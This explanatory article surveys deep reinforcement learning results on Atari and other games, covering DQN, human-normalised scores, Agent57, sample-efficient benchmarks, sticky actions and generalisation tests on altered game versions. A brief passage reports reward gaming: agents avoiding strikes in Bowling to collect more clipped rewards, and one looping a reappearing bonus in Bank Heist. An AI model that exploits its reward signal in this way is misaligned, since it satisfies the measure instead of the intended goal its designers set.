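# Landmark game results in deep reinforcement learning, and why agents were tested where they were trained

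## What can be new to a game-playing agent when it is tested?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network with many layers makes the program's decisions. The field developed largely through work on games. Between 2013 and 2019, researchers, many of them at the London company DeepMind, trained agents that reached or passed human scores on Atari video games, in three-dimensional mazes, at the board game Go and at the strategy game StarCraft. They also used such agents to study conflict and cooperation in simple multiplayer games.

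Most of these agents were tested in the environment they had trained in. This measures how well an agent plays a familiar game. It gives much less information about how the agent would play a changed version of the game, on an unfamiliar map or against an unfamiliar opponent, though how much less depends on what differed between training and test.

### Agents, environments and policies

The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is the game or simulated world it acts in, including the rules, layout and rewards. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the picture on the screen, and picks an action, such as pushing the joystick left. The environment then updates and returns a new observation and a reward, a number that in Atari games is the change in score. An episode is one playthrough, from the start to game over. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick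 actions based on what it observes, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent earns more reward.

Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process, written (S, A, p, r) in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017). S is the set of states and A the set of actions; p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return from step t is Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …, where each R is a reward and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

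Deep reinforcement learning uses a deep neural network to cope with a large number of states. In a very small game, a program can keep a table with one entry for every state and action. An Atari game has far too many states for that, so earlier programs reduced each screen to features designed by hand. A deep network learns its own features from the pixels. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that games researchers widely thought neural networks too slow and inaccurate for such work until one learned to play Atari games from pixels in 2013. Two years later, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues described a fuller version, the deep Q-network (DQN), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. Its input is the four most recent frames, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. It estimates the future return for each available action, and the agent nearly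 always takes the action with the highest estimate.

Unlike a table, a network also gives an answer for a screen that never came up in training. For a long time, "generalisation" in reinforcement learning meant playing well in new states of the same environment. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the word for the harder task of playing well in levels or environments left out of training. The difference matters when reading older papers. Mnih and colleagues wrote that agents must "generalize past experience to new situations", but the situations in their tests were new moments in games the agents had trained on.

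### One learning method, 49 policies

A learning method is the procedure that produces a policy. The headline result for DQN was that one method played 49 Atari games, but "a different network was trained on each game", as Mnih and colleagues state in their methods section. They ran the same procedure 49 times, with the same network design and settings. Each run started from random weights, used about 38 days of game time and produced a policy for one game. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (Daley and Amato, 2021) puts the total at about 5.2 years of play. The size of the networks' output layer varied, because each network had one output for every valid action and the games allowed between 4 and 18 actions.

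Researchers can show that a learning method works on many games by training a new agent on each one. To show that a trained agent can handle a game it has not seen, they have to test that agent on something outside its training, with no further learning, which is called a zero-shot test. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between a single versatile algorithm and trained agents that can handle variations of their task.

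A learning method can itself fit some games too closely, because researchers tune its settings, such as how much to change the network after each batch of experience, by trying them out on games. Machado and colleagues therefore recommend tuning a method on some games and judging it on others. DQN came fairly close to this standard. Mnih and colleagues chose its settings through an informal search on five games (Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider) and used the same settings for the other 44. Those 44 games were new to the method, because nobody had tuned it on them, but every policy was tested on the game it had been trained on.

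### Four things that can be new

When a trained policy is tested, the starting state, the level, the game's rules or appearance, or the other players can be new.

The mildest of these changes is a new starting state, which leaves the game, its rules and its graphics the same. In the emulator that researchers use for Atari, each game originally began in the same state every time, and the same actions always led to the same outcome, so testers vary the start. With a "no-op" start, the agent does nothing for a varying number of steps before it begins to play. With a "human start", it takes over in the middle of a game that a person has been playing. The type of start can make a large difference to the score. On the game Asterix, *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives DQN a score of 70% from no-op starts and −0.5% from human starts, on a scale where random play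 is 0% and a human tester is 100%. Some researchers object that human play is a biased sample of starting points.

A level is one arrangement of a game's walls, platforms and enemies. Many research games use procedural generation, in which an algorithm builds each level from a number called a random seed, so new levels never run out. In the standard protocol for Procgen, a suite of such games from OpenAI, the agent trains on 200 fixed levels and then plays levels drawn from everything the generator can produce. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) similarly trained agents on one pool of mazes and tested them on another. New levels of this sort still come from the same generator as the training levels. A harder test uses types of level that the training set did not contain.

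Changes to the rules or appearance go further, since they alter the game itself. Blüml and colleagues made such changes to Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory, because the games' source code is not public. In their version of Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across a busy road, the cars stand still. In other versions, objects have new colours. A new colour doesn't change which action is right, but a new rule may. Changing the rewards can make the test unfair. If the agent gets no sign that the goal has changed, a single policy may be unable to do well on both the old and new goals, in which case a low score is not the fault of the training.

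Finally, the other players can be new. In Go, the board and rules stay the same, and much of what is new to an agent comes from its opponent. In a cooperative game, it may come from an unfamiliar partner. Kirk and colleagues note that the mathematics could be the same for new co-players, but leave them out of their survey because researchers tackle this problem with different methods. The line between new players and new rules is not always clear. The opponent in Atari's Pong is a fixed routine inside the game, so a change to its behaviour is best counted as a change of rules.

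In terms of a Markov decision process, a new starting state or level changes where an episode begins. New rules change the transition function p or the reward function r, and a new appearance changes what the agent observes in each state. New co-players change p, because their moves are part of how the environment responds to the agent.

### The generalisation gap

In supervised learning, a program learns from labelled examples and is routinely tested on examples it hasn't seen. Researchers who train a program to name the animals in photographs, for example, keep some photographs out of training and measure its accuracy on those. A program that had only memorised the training photographs would do badly. Zhang and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning, by contrast, is formally set up as continual learning, in which an agent keeps collecting reward and there is no separate test stage.

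Researchers can add the check by holding out some levels. The generalisation gap of a policy π is then

gap(π) = average return on training levels − average return on held-out levels.

An agent's gap is its training reward minus its test reward, because training raises reward. In supervised learning, training lowers error, so the gap is test error minus training error. In the mazes of Zhang and colleagues, the maximum reward per episode is always 2.1. An agent that earned 2.1 in its training mazes and 0.6 in new ones would have a gap of 1.5.

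The gap can mislead when reported alone. An agent that acts at random is equally bad everywhere and has a gap of about zero. Held-out levels may also happen to be easier or harder than the training levels, which shrinks or widens the gap regardless of the agent. Kirk and colleagues therefore want researchers to report performance on the held-out levels first, with the gap beside it. They add in a footnote that the gap is always zero when the training and test levels are identical. This point bears most on the landmark results, because an agent tested on the levels it was trained on has a gap of zero whether it has memorised those levels or could play any level.

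### The human-normalised score

The figure that most often accompanies Atari results measures something else, namely skill at a game, and it has no term for novelty. Atari games award points on very different scales, so Mnih and colleagues converted each score to a percentage:

human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random).

Here "random" is the score of a program that presses buttons at random, and "human" is the score of a professional games tester. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, random play scored 1.7, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. The formula gives 100 × (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7), or about 1,327%, which means that DQN's lead over random play was about 13 times the tester's.

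The 30.1 contributes as much to the size of that figure as the 399.5 does. The tester had practised each game for about two hours, compared with 38 days for DQN, and then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each. When the human score is only slightly better than random, the percentage can become very large. DQN's highest percentage was 2,539%, on Video Pinball, where it scored about two and a half times as many points as the tester, whose score was only 6% above that of random play.

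In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde describe the usual human reference score as a beginner's and propose using world records instead. The table compares DQN's scores with both and also includes a Breakout result from human starts, reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015).

| Game and human reference | Random | Human | DQN | Normalised score |
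|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, professional tester | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Breakout, professional tester, human starts | 1.6 | 27.9 | 303.9 | 1,149% |
| Breakout, world record | 1.7 | 864 | 401.2 | 46% |
| Video Pinball, professional tester | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| Video Pinball, world record | 16,257 | 89,218,328 | 42,684 | 0.03% |

World records are a severe standard, and not quite a fair one for DQN. Record holders often played for hours, while DQN had to stop after five minutes, and in games like Video Pinball points accumulate with time. Still, the comparison shows how much the result depends on which human is chosen. Across 58 Atari games, Toromanoff and colleagues found that the median world record is about 4,400% on the usual scale, so a player can score far above 100% and still be much worse than the best people.

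Small changes to the reference scores also affect the result. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still normalises by reference scores from the DQN era, but lists the human score on Breakout as 30.5. That value raises DQN's score from 1,327% to 1,387% for the same play. Later agents have scored much higher on both scales, but the two scales still give very different results. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that an agent called LBC averages 11,236% when normalised by the human tester's scores, and about 77% when normalised by world records.

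## What did the Atari results show, and what did "human-level" mean?

DQN combined Q-learning, an established way of learning from rewards, with a convolutional neural network, which had recently brought large gains in image recognition. Earlier attempts to combine reinforcement learning with neural networks had a mixed record. In the early 1990s, TD-Gammon learned to play backgammon at a superhuman level by playing against itself. Attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers were less successful, and Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues recall in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) that many researchers came to see backgammon as a special case. Other researchers showed that Q-learning's estimates could diverge, or grow without limit, when a neural network produced them. Most of the field went back to simpler linear methods. Much of DQN's design is meant to keep training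 stable.

### How DQN learns

The Atari console draws 60 frames a second, each 210 by 160 pixels. DQN converts each frame to an 84-by-84 grid of brightness values and stacks the four most recent grids as its input. It chooses an action on every fourth frame and repeats that action in between, so it makes 15 decisions a second.

The stack passes through three convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image; the first layer in DQN has 32 filters, each covering 8 by 8 pixels. Because the same filter runs at every position, one that responds to a bullet in the top left corner also responds to a bullet anywhere else. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, and a layer of 512 units then combines information from the whole screen. The network outputs one number per action, written Q(s, a), which estimates the return the agent will get if it takes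 action a in situation s and plays as well as possible from then on.

Q-learning trains these estimates by making them consistent with each other. If the estimates were perfect, the value of an action would equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation, s′:

Q\*(s, a) = E[r + γ · max Q\*(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the next actions a′, E stands for the average over what the game might do next, and DQN uses a discount factor γ of 0.99. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides. The loss is

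L(θ) = E[(y − Q(s, a; θ))²], where y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

Here θ is the network's current weights and θ⁻ is an older copy of them. Suppose that in Breakout the network estimates the value of moving left at 4.0. The move earns a reward of 1, and the older copy estimates the value of the best action on the next screen at 4.0. The target y is then 1 + 0.99 × 4.0 = 4.96, so training adjusts the weights to raise the first estimate towards 4.96. Over millions of such corrections, the estimates for earlier decisions come to reflect later rewards. In one Breakout game that Mnih and colleagues describe in their 2015 paper, the predicted value was about 17 while the agent was clearing the lowest bricks. It rose to about 21 just before the ball broke through to the top of the wall, where it could bounce around and clear many bricks by itself.

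The older copy θ⁻ is called the target network. If DQN calculated y with the current weights, an update that raised Q(s, a) would often also raise the value of the next screen, and therefore the target, so the estimates could oscillate or diverge. DQN therefore keeps the copy fixed for a set number of updates before refreshing it. The 2013 version had no separate copy.

DQN also uses experience replay as a safeguard, because successive frames look almost the same. It stores its most recent million experiences, each made up of a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation, and draws 32 at random for every update. Without replay, the agent's current habits would dominate its training data, so an agent that preferred to move left would learn mostly from the left side of the screen. Replay also lets the program use each experience many times. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis,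 2015) reports that performance deteriorated severely when the team switched replay off.

The agent also has to try actions it doesn't yet rate highly. DQN does this with "epsilon-greedy" exploration, in which it acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Over the first million frames, ε falls from 1 to 0.1, and then stays there for the rest of training.

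DQN clips rewards during training, counting every gain in points as +1 and every loss as −1. This allows one learning rate to work for games with very different scoring, but the agent can no longer tell a large reward from a small one. Toromanoff and colleagues found that later agents with the same clipping learned to avoid strikes and spares in Bowling, because knocking the pins down one by one produced more separate rewards.

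### From seven games to 49

The 2013 paper covered seven games. It used a smaller network than the 2015 version and a fifth as many training frames. Mnih and colleagues compared the agent's average scores with those of an expert player who had spent about two hours on each game.

| Game | Random play | DQN (2013) | Expert human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
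| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

DQN beat the expert at Breakout, Enduro and Pong, where quick reactions matter a lot. It did worst at Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders because, according to the paper, they require strategies that extend over a long time. All seven runs used the same settings except the one on Space Invaders. The program normally chose an action on every fourth frame, but the lasers in that game blink in step with this cycle and would have been invisible, so it chose one on every third frame instead. The 2015 version removed the problem by merging each frame with the one before it.

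In 2015 Mnih and colleagues extended the test to 49 games. DQN outscored the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of them, although those methods had trained on far less data. Its human-normalised score was above 75% on 29 games and lowest, near zero, on Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, keys and locked rooms. A player may need hundreds of well-chosen actions to earn any points there, and an agent that explores by pressing random buttons almost never gets that far.

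Each trained agent played 30 episodes of up to five minutes. Each episode began with up to 30 steps in which the agent did nothing, and 5% of its later actions were random. The human tester used the same emulator and could not pause, save or reload, and neither the tester nor the agent had sound. The conditions still favoured the program, because the tester had to keep up with a game running at full speed. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) points out that in standard benchmarks the game waits for the agent to choose an action before anything moves.

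### What "human-level" meant

The 2015 paper has "human-level control" in its title and sets the threshold for human level at 75% of the tester's score. DQN reached that threshold on 29 games and fell below it on 20. The abstract describes play comparable to the tester's "across a set of 49 games", which refers to the set as a whole but can easily be read as covering every game. Daley and Amato describe the result more precisely, crediting DQN with human-level performance on a majority of the games.

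The human reference was uncertain. The 2013 expert lost at Pong by 3 points, but the human in the reference table of *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* won by 14.6. DQN's score of 20 is about 232% against the 2013 expert and about 115% against the later reference. The later human score is about 50% higher than the earlier one on Seaquest and almost a third lower on Q*bert. Scores from a few people with a few hours' practice will vary this much, so the difference between an agent scoring 90% and one scoring 110% means little.

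Beyond high scores, the abstract describes agents that must derive efficient representations from complex sensory input and use them to cope with new situations. The scores are good evidence that DQN could learn useful representations, since it started from pixels and the same procedure worked on driving, boxing and shooting games, but they are evidence of generalisation only within each game. Mnih and colleagues examined this generalisation more closely in Space Invaders. They ran the trained network on screens from 30 minutes of human play and two hours of its own play, then mapped the activity of its last hidden layer. The two sets of screens produced similar patterns, which suggests that the network's representations also applied to positions another player had reached in the same game.

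### How much did the network have to discover?

DQN's success does not by itself show that each network had learned what mattered in its game. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2016) tested that idea in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* by trying to match DQN without a deep network. They used the same fixed features for every game and a linear method, which learns one weight for each combination of feature and action, then scores each action by adding up its weights for the features present.

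They started from an older feature set that divides the screen into tiles and records which colours appear in each. They then added, one at a time, properties that DQN has by design. The first addition captured relative position, with features such as "there is a yellow pixel three tiles below a red pixel" anywhere on the screen. The next captured movement by comparing the current screen with the one five frames earlier. The last treated neighbouring pixels of the same colour as a single object. The final set had about 115 million possible features, most of which never appear in a given game.

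Using only relative positions, the linear agent won at Pong by an average of 10.9 points. Adding movement raised this to 18.9, and adding objects raised it to 20.1, close to the maximum of 21. Liang and colleagues trained the agent 24 separate times on each of the 49 games. The best run passed DQN's 75% threshold on 34 games, and the median run passed it on 20. DQN passed it on 29.

The way the DQN team measured its results makes a closer comparison difficult. The team trained the agent only once per game, so nobody could tell a typical run from a lucky one. It also tested the agent every 4 million frames during training and reported the best version, which hides any later collapse. Many of the linear agents did collapse this way on Up 'n Down, improving steadily and then suddenly losing most of their skill. DQN also had game-specific help, because it used only the buttons that had an effect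 in each game and treated the loss of a life as the end of an episode during training. In the main comparison, the linear agents used the same limited set of buttons but did not treat a lost life as the end of an episode.

Liang and colleagues judge their method competitive with DQN but probably slightly worse overall. Even so, the result implies that much of DQN's success came from general assumptions built into its network's structure. These assumptions happen to suit Atari games, where small objects move about and their relative positions matter. High scores are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned something deep about a particular game. But the result does not make the deep network redundant. The linear features rely on a palette of 128 colours and on objects made of flat blocks of colour, and people designed them with DQN as an example. DQN also remained well ahead on some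 games, including Breakout, where seeing the whole screen helps.

### Above the human baseline on all 57 games

Over the next five years, researchers raised the average score to many times DQN's, but scores on a handful of games hardly improved. By 2019 the best methods beat the human baseline on 51 or 52 of the 57 games that had become the standard set, but they learned almost nothing on some of the rest. Average scores concealed these failures. MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans ahead, scored 27,469% on Beam Rider but did no better than random play on Venture.

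Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) tried to fix these failures in *Agent57*. Some of the remaining games, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, are hard to explore. In others, the reward comes long after the actions that earned it. In Skiing, the player has to ski downhill through a series of gates, and each missed gate adds a five-second penalty, but the game gives its only reward at the end of the run.

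Agent57 builds on an earlier agent called Never Give Up, which gives itself a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. It learns a family of 32 policies, each with its own weight on the bonus, βⱼ, and its own discount factor, γⱼ. Policy j learns from the reward

game reward + βⱼ × novelty bonus

A policy with a high βⱼ explores, and one with a βⱼ of zero plays for points. The discount factors range from 0.99 to 0.9999. At 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its value, but at 0.9999 it counts for about 90%. Badia and colleagues found that an earlier agent could beat the human score on Skiing with the higher value, but using it on every game made training very unstable. Agent57 therefore has a controller that chooses a policy at the start of each episode, favouring those that have recently scored well while still trying others. It can settle on a high discount factor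 for Skiing and a lower one elsewhere. The agent also uses separate networks for the game reward and the novelty bonus, because a single network worked poorly when the two differed greatly in size.

The result was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to score above the human baseline on all 57 games. It passed the baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames per game, or about 2.6 years of continuous play. Skiing took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years. The baseline for Skiing was unusually demanding because the human tester's score was 92% of the way from random play to the best possible score.

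MuZero had a higher median score across the games than Agent57, at 2,382% against 1,933%. Agent57's contribution was to learn every game in the collection to at least a reasonable standard with one method and one set of settings. Badia and colleagues describe the human baseline in roughly those terms, as a mark of "reasonable performance" that may underestimate what people can do.

Later work greatly reduced the amount of play needed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) presents an agent called MEME and reports its scores after 200 million frames, the same amount of play DQN had. On Asterix, MEME scored about 862,000, more than the 763,000 that Agent57 reached after 90 billion frames. On Alien, it scored 41,000, well below Agent57's 253,000 but above the usual human reference score of about 7,100.

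### Against the best human players

Agents looked much weaker when compared with human world records. A year before Agent57, Toromanoff and colleagues tested Rainbow, a 2017 agent that combines six improvements to DQN, and their own stronger version, Rainbow-IQN. On the median game, Rainbow-IQN got only 3.1% of the way from random play to the world record, and it beat the record on 4 of the 58 games. After Agent57 appeared, *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argued that agents were still far from superhuman and that researchers should compare them with records on all 57 games.

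Part of the gap comes from time limits. Most later papers allowed 30 minutes per episode instead of DQN's five, which makes scores about six times as high on easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, where a good agent never dies. Human scores from five-minute episodes are therefore a poor standard for these longer runs. Many agents also reached the 30-minute limit on the same games with almost identical scores, so the benchmark could no longer separate them. However, when Toromanoff and colleagues removed the limit, Rainbow-IQN's median rose only from 2.8% to 3.1%, so lack of time explains little of the shortfall on a typical game.

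In Bank Heist, the agent found that bonuses reappeared whenever it changed levels, and it kept collecting the same one until time ran out. In River Raid, a player can shoot fuel containers for immediate points or pick them up to fly longer. The agent shot them and soon died. A person knows what fuel is for before playing, and probably also knows to climb ladders and avoid skulls.

### Learning from two hours of play

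This prior knowledge is one reason the tester needed only two hours of practice per game, while DQN needed 38 days. The difference matters a great deal for a robot, which has to gather its experience in real time, but less in a simulator, where Daley and Amato could run DQN's full training on one game in nine hours on a single desktop graphics card.

Researchers measure progress on this with a benchmark called Atari 100k, which gives an agent 100,000 decisions per game. That is 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play, which is close to what the tester had. The benchmark covers 26 games, not including Montezuma's Revenge. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) note in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* that these games need no advanced exploration or memory.

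One successful approach is to learn more from each experience. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), an agent from 2023, uses a much larger network than DQN and makes up to eight training updates per decision, while DQN makes one every four decisions. Training this much on so little data can cause overfitting, so BBF periodically resets part of its network. It also learns to predict its own internal description of future screens, so it can learn even when it isn't scoring points. Feigenbaum and colleagues describe BBF's results on the benchmark as superhuman.

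Their own agent, from November 2026, trains five BBF networks side by side and averages their estimates, which reduces random error. To save computing time, they limited all agents to two updates per decision. With this limit, BBF scored 0.84 and the five-network version 0.96, where 1 is the human reference. A single network of similar total size scored 0.72, so the gain did not come from size alone. The five networks needed about eight times as much computing time as one.

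The score of 0.96 is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all results. This keeps a few very high scores on easy games such as Breakout from dominating, but it also drops the lowest quarter, so an agent can fail completely at several games and still get a score that nearly matches the human's.

The choice of average matters just as much for agents that learn a "world model", a network that predicts what will happen next in the game, and then practise inside it. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a mean of 156.6% of the human score but a median of 71.3% for its own agent, and a mean of 146% but a median of 37% for a rival called DIAMOND. On a typical game, these agents still score clearly below a person with the same amount of practice. Unlike DQN, DyMoDreamer also needed a special setting for one game, Freeway, because an agent that moves at random will almost never get its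 chicken across the road within two hours.

Other recent systems begin with far more knowledge than DQN had. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a short Python program to play each of six Atari games. After every episode, the model received the score and a record of the play, and revised the program. In Pong, an early version moved the paddle towards the ball's current position, kept arriving late and lost by 8 points. The next version aimed for where the ball would be five steps later and won by 18, after about 25,000 steps of play in total. The programs beat PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, on all six games when PPO trained for 100,000 steps, and on three when it trained for 20 million.

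This is very fast learning, but the task was easier than DQN's because the programs received a list of objects with their positions and speeds and did not have to interpret pixels. The reported score is from the best episode of each run. The language model may also have started with a good deal of information about Pong, as most people would.

Games that are new to everyone allow a fairer comparison. In *Reason to Play* (2026), people won 76% of the levels in such games, typically after about 73 steps. The best language models trained to reason at length needed a similar number of steps, and one of them, DeepSeek V3.2, solved 87% of levels. The deep reinforcement learning agents typically took 10 to 100 times as many steps on the levels they solved.

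Most Atari research still measures performance in the game the agent is learning. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), a study of ten hard games, reports scores from the last tenth of training, with no separate test. This avoids the old problem of reporting only an agent's best moment, but it doesn't show how the agent would cope with any change.

Javed and colleagues built a robot that watches an Atari screen through a camera and moves a real joystick, with a delay of about 165 milliseconds, similar to a person's reaction time. The game keeps running during the delay. Their agent learned six games, in runs that averaged five to six hours. When they moved policies from one robot to another, small differences between the training conditions and the conditions of use could make performance significantly worse, even though the game was the same.

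## Had Atari agents learned the game or only the version they trained on?

The Atari 2600 console had no source of random numbers, and the original Arcade Learning Environment, the standard emulator for Atari research, added none. Almost every game was therefore fully predictable, so an agent could score well without looking at the screen by replaying a fixed list of moves (an open-loop action sequence).

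### A program that only memorises

*The Arcade Learning Environment*, a 2015 paper by Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, describes a program called the Brute that keeps a tree of every sequence of moves it has tried. Each point in the tree stands for all the actions and screens since the start of the game. Because the game always responds in the same way, the Brute has to try a move only once from each point to know where it leads and how much it scores. It works back from the ends of the branches to find the best sequence so far, then replays it with an occasional random move in search of a better one.

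The Brute treats every history as separate, so nothing it learns in one position carries over to another that looks almost the same. According to Machado and colleagues, it still beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. They later ran it on five games for 50 million frames each and compared its average scores near the end of training with DQN's. It scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders, but only 1.1 on Freeway, where DQN scored 32.2.

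The Brute's success shows that a high score in the original emulator cannot rule out memorisation, though it doesn't show that DQN had memorised its games too.

### Adding randomness

Researchers tried several ways to make memorisation fail. No-op starts, in which the agent first sits idle, change the starting state, so a single script no longer works. But the game is still fully predictable afterwards, and a program could learn a separate script for each start. In Freeway, the idle steps have no effect.

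Human starts put the agent in much more varied positions, but the game is again predictable from then on, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well. Human starts also make scores harder to compare. An agent can win a full game of Pong by 21 points, but not if it takes over halfway through.

Another option is to replace some of the agent's actions with random ones throughout the game, as the DQN team did with 5% of actions. This disrupts any script, but it can also ruin good play. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and can lose a life with one wrong hop over the edge. OpenAI's Gym software instead made each action last for a random number of frames. The agent still chooses every action, but it can't respond to what happens while an action is running.

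Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions as a standard. On every frame, the emulator carries out the agent's chosen action with probability 0.75 and repeats the previous action with probability 0.25. The agent can choose a new action at any time. In Q\*bert, it can release the joystick just before landing, and the earlier move will probably stop before it carries the agent over the edge.

Randomly repeating the previous action can break a memorised sequence. Suppose the player is already moving right, and the script for the next five frames is right, right, jump, left, left. A repeat on either of the first two frames changes nothing, because the previous action was also "right". On the third frame, the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating "right" instead of jumping. If it does, the script still sends "left" on the fourth frame, so the jump never happens. A policy that uses the screen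 could respond to the obstacle still in front of the player and try again to jump.

A delay can occur only when the action changes, so the chance that a script with n changes runs exactly on time is 0.75ⁿ. That is 56% for the two changes in this example, 0.3% for 20 changes, and about one in three trillion for 100. Agents like DQN hold each action for four frames, so the chance that the emulator skips one completely is only 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. But actions often start a frame late, and one late frame can change everything that follows.

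Machado and colleagues compared the Brute, DQN and the linear agent of Liang and colleagues with and without sticky actions:

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | Linear agent | Linear agent, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
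| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost between 62% and 96% of its score on the four games where it had scored more than a point or two. DQN never lost more than 11%. This is good evidence that DQN's learning method doesn't depend on a predictable game, but weaker evidence about networks trained in the old emulator, because the agents tested with sticky actions had also trained with them. Machado and colleagues reproduce an older experiment, with a different kind of agent, that did separate the learning method from the trained agent. Agents trained in the predictable games did much worse once the testers added mild randomness, while agents trained with some randomness coped better.

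Sticky actions were one part of a wider protocol, which also scores an agent by its average over the last 100 training episodes instead of by its best saved version. Scores under the full protocol can differ greatly from those of 2015. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) reports an average of 73 for DQN on Breakout after 100 million frames, compared with 401 in the 2015 paper. Sticky actions probably explain little of the gap, since they hardly affected DQN elsewhere. The 2015 agent had trained for twice as long, and its team had picked the best version.

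Sticky actions make it impractical to replay a script, but they don't change the game's layout, colours or rules. Zhang and colleagues also found that added randomness can fail to reveal overfitting. Changing the game itself is a stronger test for overfitting.

### Rearranged Breakout

In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues trained agents on standard Breakout and then tested them on altered versions, including one with an extra wall in the middle of the screen, one with an offset paddle, and one that involved juggling. The objects were in new positions but moved the same way as before.

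The Schema Network learns small rules of cause and effect, called schemas, instead of a direct link from screen to action. Its input is a list of objects with their positions and other properties. For instance, one schema might be that a ball next to a wall will move away from it on the next step. The program adds schemas one at a time. Each new one has to be correct every time it applies in the data and explain some events that the existing schemas don't. To choose its actions, the program works backwards from a future reward to the steps that would bring it about. The rules refer to nearby objects rather than fixed places on the screen, so they still apply when someone moves the wall.

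The Schema Network played the altered versions without more training. It also learned faster and transferred better than A3C, a leading deep reinforcement learning method of the time, and Progressive Networks, which extends A3C by reusing features from earlier tasks but still has to train on each new one. The comparison was unequal because a separate vision system had already found the objects for the Schema Network. Its learning procedure also assumes that the same situation never leads to two different outcomes, which suits a predictable game better than most real problems. Still, the result shows that an agent trained on only one version of a game can play others.

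### Built-in modes and difficulty settings

Researchers who design their own variants could, even unintentionally, choose ones that make agents fail. Farebrother and colleagues avoided this by using the modes and difficulty settings that came with the original games. The emulator supports 414 combinations of these across 48 games, all created decades ago to entertain people.

They trained DQN on the default versions of four games for 50 million frames and then tested it on nine other versions. The table gives its average scores over five runs, along with the scores of agents trained from scratch on each version and of a player that always takes the single best action. The "regularised" agents are described below.

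| Version | DQN from default game | Regularised DQN from default game | DQN trained on this version | One fixed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Freeway, heavier and faster traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Freeway, heavier traffic, collisions send player to start | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| HERO, starts at level 5 | 82 | 117 | 1,425 | 76 |
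| HERO, starts at a later level | 34 | 30 | 326 | 12 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43 | 31 | 68 | 1.8 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 456 | 754 | 193 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields, wider ship | 140 | 146 | 699 | 181 |
| Space Invaders, hidden aliens | 179 | 290 | 518 | 175 |

In several versions, the agent trained on the default game did about as well as a player that always repeats the same action, or worse. In Freeway with heavier traffic, repeating one action scored 5.0, while the default-game agent scored 0.2. That version was hard to learn anyway, as even an agent trained on it scored only 4.8. The failures are clearest in versions that DQN could learn well, such as Space Invaders with moving shields and Freeway with cars that change speed. In that Freeway version, the default-game agent scored about half as much as one trained on it. The default-game agent did best on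 Breakout with hidden bricks, perhaps because it could still see the ball and the paddle.

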